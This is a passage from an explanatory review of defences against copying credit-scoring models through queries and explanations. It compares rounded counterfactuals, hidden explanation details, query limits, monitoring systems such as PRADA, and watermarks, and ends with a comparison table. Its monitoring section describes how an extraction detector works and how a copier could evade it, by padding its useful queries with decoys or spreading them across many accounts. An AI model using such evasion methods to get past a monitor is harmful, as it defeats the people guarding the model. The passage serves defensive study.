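Hiding the probability multiplied the queries needed to copy a logistic regression by about fifty in experiments by Tramèr and colleagues, but it makes much less difference for some other models. With neural networks for images, *PRADA* (2018) found that a surrogate trained on probabilities agreed with the target on test cases at most 3 percentage points more often than one trained on decisions alone. Applicants lose little when a lender hides the probability, because it doesn't tell them what to change.

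Rounding is more promising for counterfactuals. If the toy lender rounds the required income up to a whole number, the applicant at (4, 3) can still win approval by following the advice, but needs a third of a unit more income than the exact answer would require. A copier who wants the exact boundary has to find the debts at which the rounded answer changes. It goes from 6 to 7 at a debt of 3.25 and from 7 to 8 at a debt of 4, so each additional 0.75 units of debt raises the required income by one unit. Finding these two points takes about twenty queries, roughly as many as copying the toy scorecard from decisions alone, whereas exact counterfactuals would have taken two. Rounding does much less to slow someone who wants only a rough copy, because two rounded answers are enough for that.

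Rounding down would be a mistake. An applicant who raised their income to 5 on the lender's advice would be refused again.

Using L1 distance to choose counterfactuals can also slow extraction, because the copier then needs about one query per input to recover a linear model, instead of one in total. Applicants only have to change one input, so this doesn't hurt them as long as they can change it. Robust counterfactuals add very little protection, and their safety margin means applicants must change slightly more than necessary. Giving counterfactuals only to refused applicants also slows the training of surrogate models, without disadvantaging those applicants.

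Withholding a detail helps only if the copier can't replace it. When Magara and colleagues removed LIME's bin edges from the service's answers, AUTOLYCUS's fidelity fell from 80.4% to 39.5% on a logistic regression trained on the crop data. CUTPURSE, which makes its own edges and needs no explanations, reached 91.6% on the same target. Testing only the older attack, AUTOLYCUS, would have made this defence look very effective. Oksuz and colleagues warn that researchers often test such defences against a fixed attacker who doesn't average noisy explanations or derive new ones from the predictions.

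### Query limits and monitoring

A query limit stops a copier only if it is lower than the number of queries the attack needs. A limit of 100 per customer would protect a neural network that takes 1,000 queries to copy, but not a linear model that takes 24 probabilities or a couple of SHAP explanations. A much lower limit would also hinder brokers and any applicant who wants to compare several loan amounts.

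Monitoring systems look for suspicious patterns in the queries instead. *PRADA* measures how far each new query is from the client's earlier queries that received the same answer. For ordinary users, these distances should roughly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Attack software often makes new inputs by moving old ones a fixed distance, which produces spikes in the distribution. *PRADA* raises an alarm when a statistical test shows that the distances depart too far from the bell curve.

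In its image experiments, *PRADA* detected two attacks on a digit classifier after 120 to 140 queries. Detecting attacks on a traffic-sign classifier took 430 to 550 queries, and one went undetected at the less sensitive settings. An older, slower attack was detected only after more than 5,000 queries. At the chosen settings, at most 0.6% of batches of ordinary queries raised a false alarm. A copier who knew how the system worked could avoid detection by adding other queries, with an estimated minimum of 3 to 10 for every useful one.

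The test needs at least 100 queries from one client, so it can't detect someone who copies a linear model with a few explanations. It also checks each client's queries separately, and the paper acknowledges that an attacker with enough clients can get around it. Pooled explanations are an extreme case of this, because each applicant sends only one genuine application.

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *D-ADD* that *PRADA* barely reacted to an attack that used natural images instead of artificial ones, which suggests that it would also miss a rival lender that submits its own customers' records. *D-ADD* compares an account's recent queries with the target's training data and returns random answers to accounts that look malicious. This would be unacceptable in lending, because applicants would get random decisions if the system wrongly flagged their broker. *PRADA* suggests blocking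 the attacker or returning the second most likely answer, which for a credit decision is the wrong one.

More recent systems try to catch copying spread across many accounts. *FlowGuard* (2026), a defence for models that detect intrusions into energy systems, checks only whether a query's content looks normal, regardless of who sent it. This approach might miss a copier who submits realistic applicants and flag a genuine applicant with an unusual history. Another option is to look for groups of related accounts, but Khilar (2026) concludes from tests on chatbot traffic in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* that this catches only some coordinated copying.

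### Watermarks

A watermark is a set of unusual answers that the owner builds into a model. A surrogate trained on those answers may repeat them, and the owner can then use them as evidence of copying. The watermark doesn't slow extraction. *Training a Secure Model Against Data-Free Model Extraction* criticises some existing defences for providing evidence only after the theft.

Watermarks also work less well when the copier needs few queries. If the lender gives unusual answers to one input in 1,000, a copier who sends 1,000 random queries has a 63% chance of receiving at least one, but one who sends 24 has only a 2% chance. Even if the surrogate repeats the watermark, the lender usually can't query the rival's model to check.

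If a watermark's unusual answers fall on realistic inputs, some applicants get the wrong decision. At a rate of one in 1,000, that would be about 100 people out of 100,000 applicants. The lender can avoid this by marking only inputs that no real person would have, but a copier who submits only realistic inputs would then never receive a watermarked answer.

### Comparing the defences

The last column of the table below concerns the duty to give accurate reasons in the US and meaningful information in the EU.

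| Defence | What it hides | Evidence | Cost to the applicant's recourse | Fit with legal duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful Defense | how many people a rule covers | more surrogate errors on two of three credit data sets | high: irrelevant conditions can mislead | doubtful if the model doesn't score the added factors |
| Private counterfactuals | realistic data and points near the boundary | fidelity close to that without counterfactuals; copier didn't adapt | high: advice often too weak | poor if following the advice wouldn't have led to approval |
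| Noise on attributions | exact contributions | under 1 point of difference in one image attack | moderate: can change the order of factors | poor if the main reasons change |
| Reason codes only | all amounts | an even fuller ranking gave no average gain in choosing queries | moderate: no target to aim for | good in the US; may be too vague in the EU |
| Counterfactuals rounded up | exact position of the boundary | toy calculation: about 20 queries instead of 2 | low: slightly more change than necessary | good if the lender says the figure is rounded |
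| L1 counterfactuals | slope of the boundary | proof for linear models: about one query per input instead of one in total | low, if the applicant can change that input | good |
| Private training | individual training records | weak protection for the model itself | indirect: a less accurate model | good |
| Random decisions near the boundary | exact position of the boundary | extraction close to 90% with many queries | very high for borderline applicants | very poor |
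| Query limits and monitoring | nothing, but can stop long attacks | fast detection of some image attacks; weak against few queries or many accounts | low, unless the service gives false answers | good if all answers stay true |
| Watermarks | nothing | evidence only after copying | low if no real applicant matches the watermark | good on the same condition |
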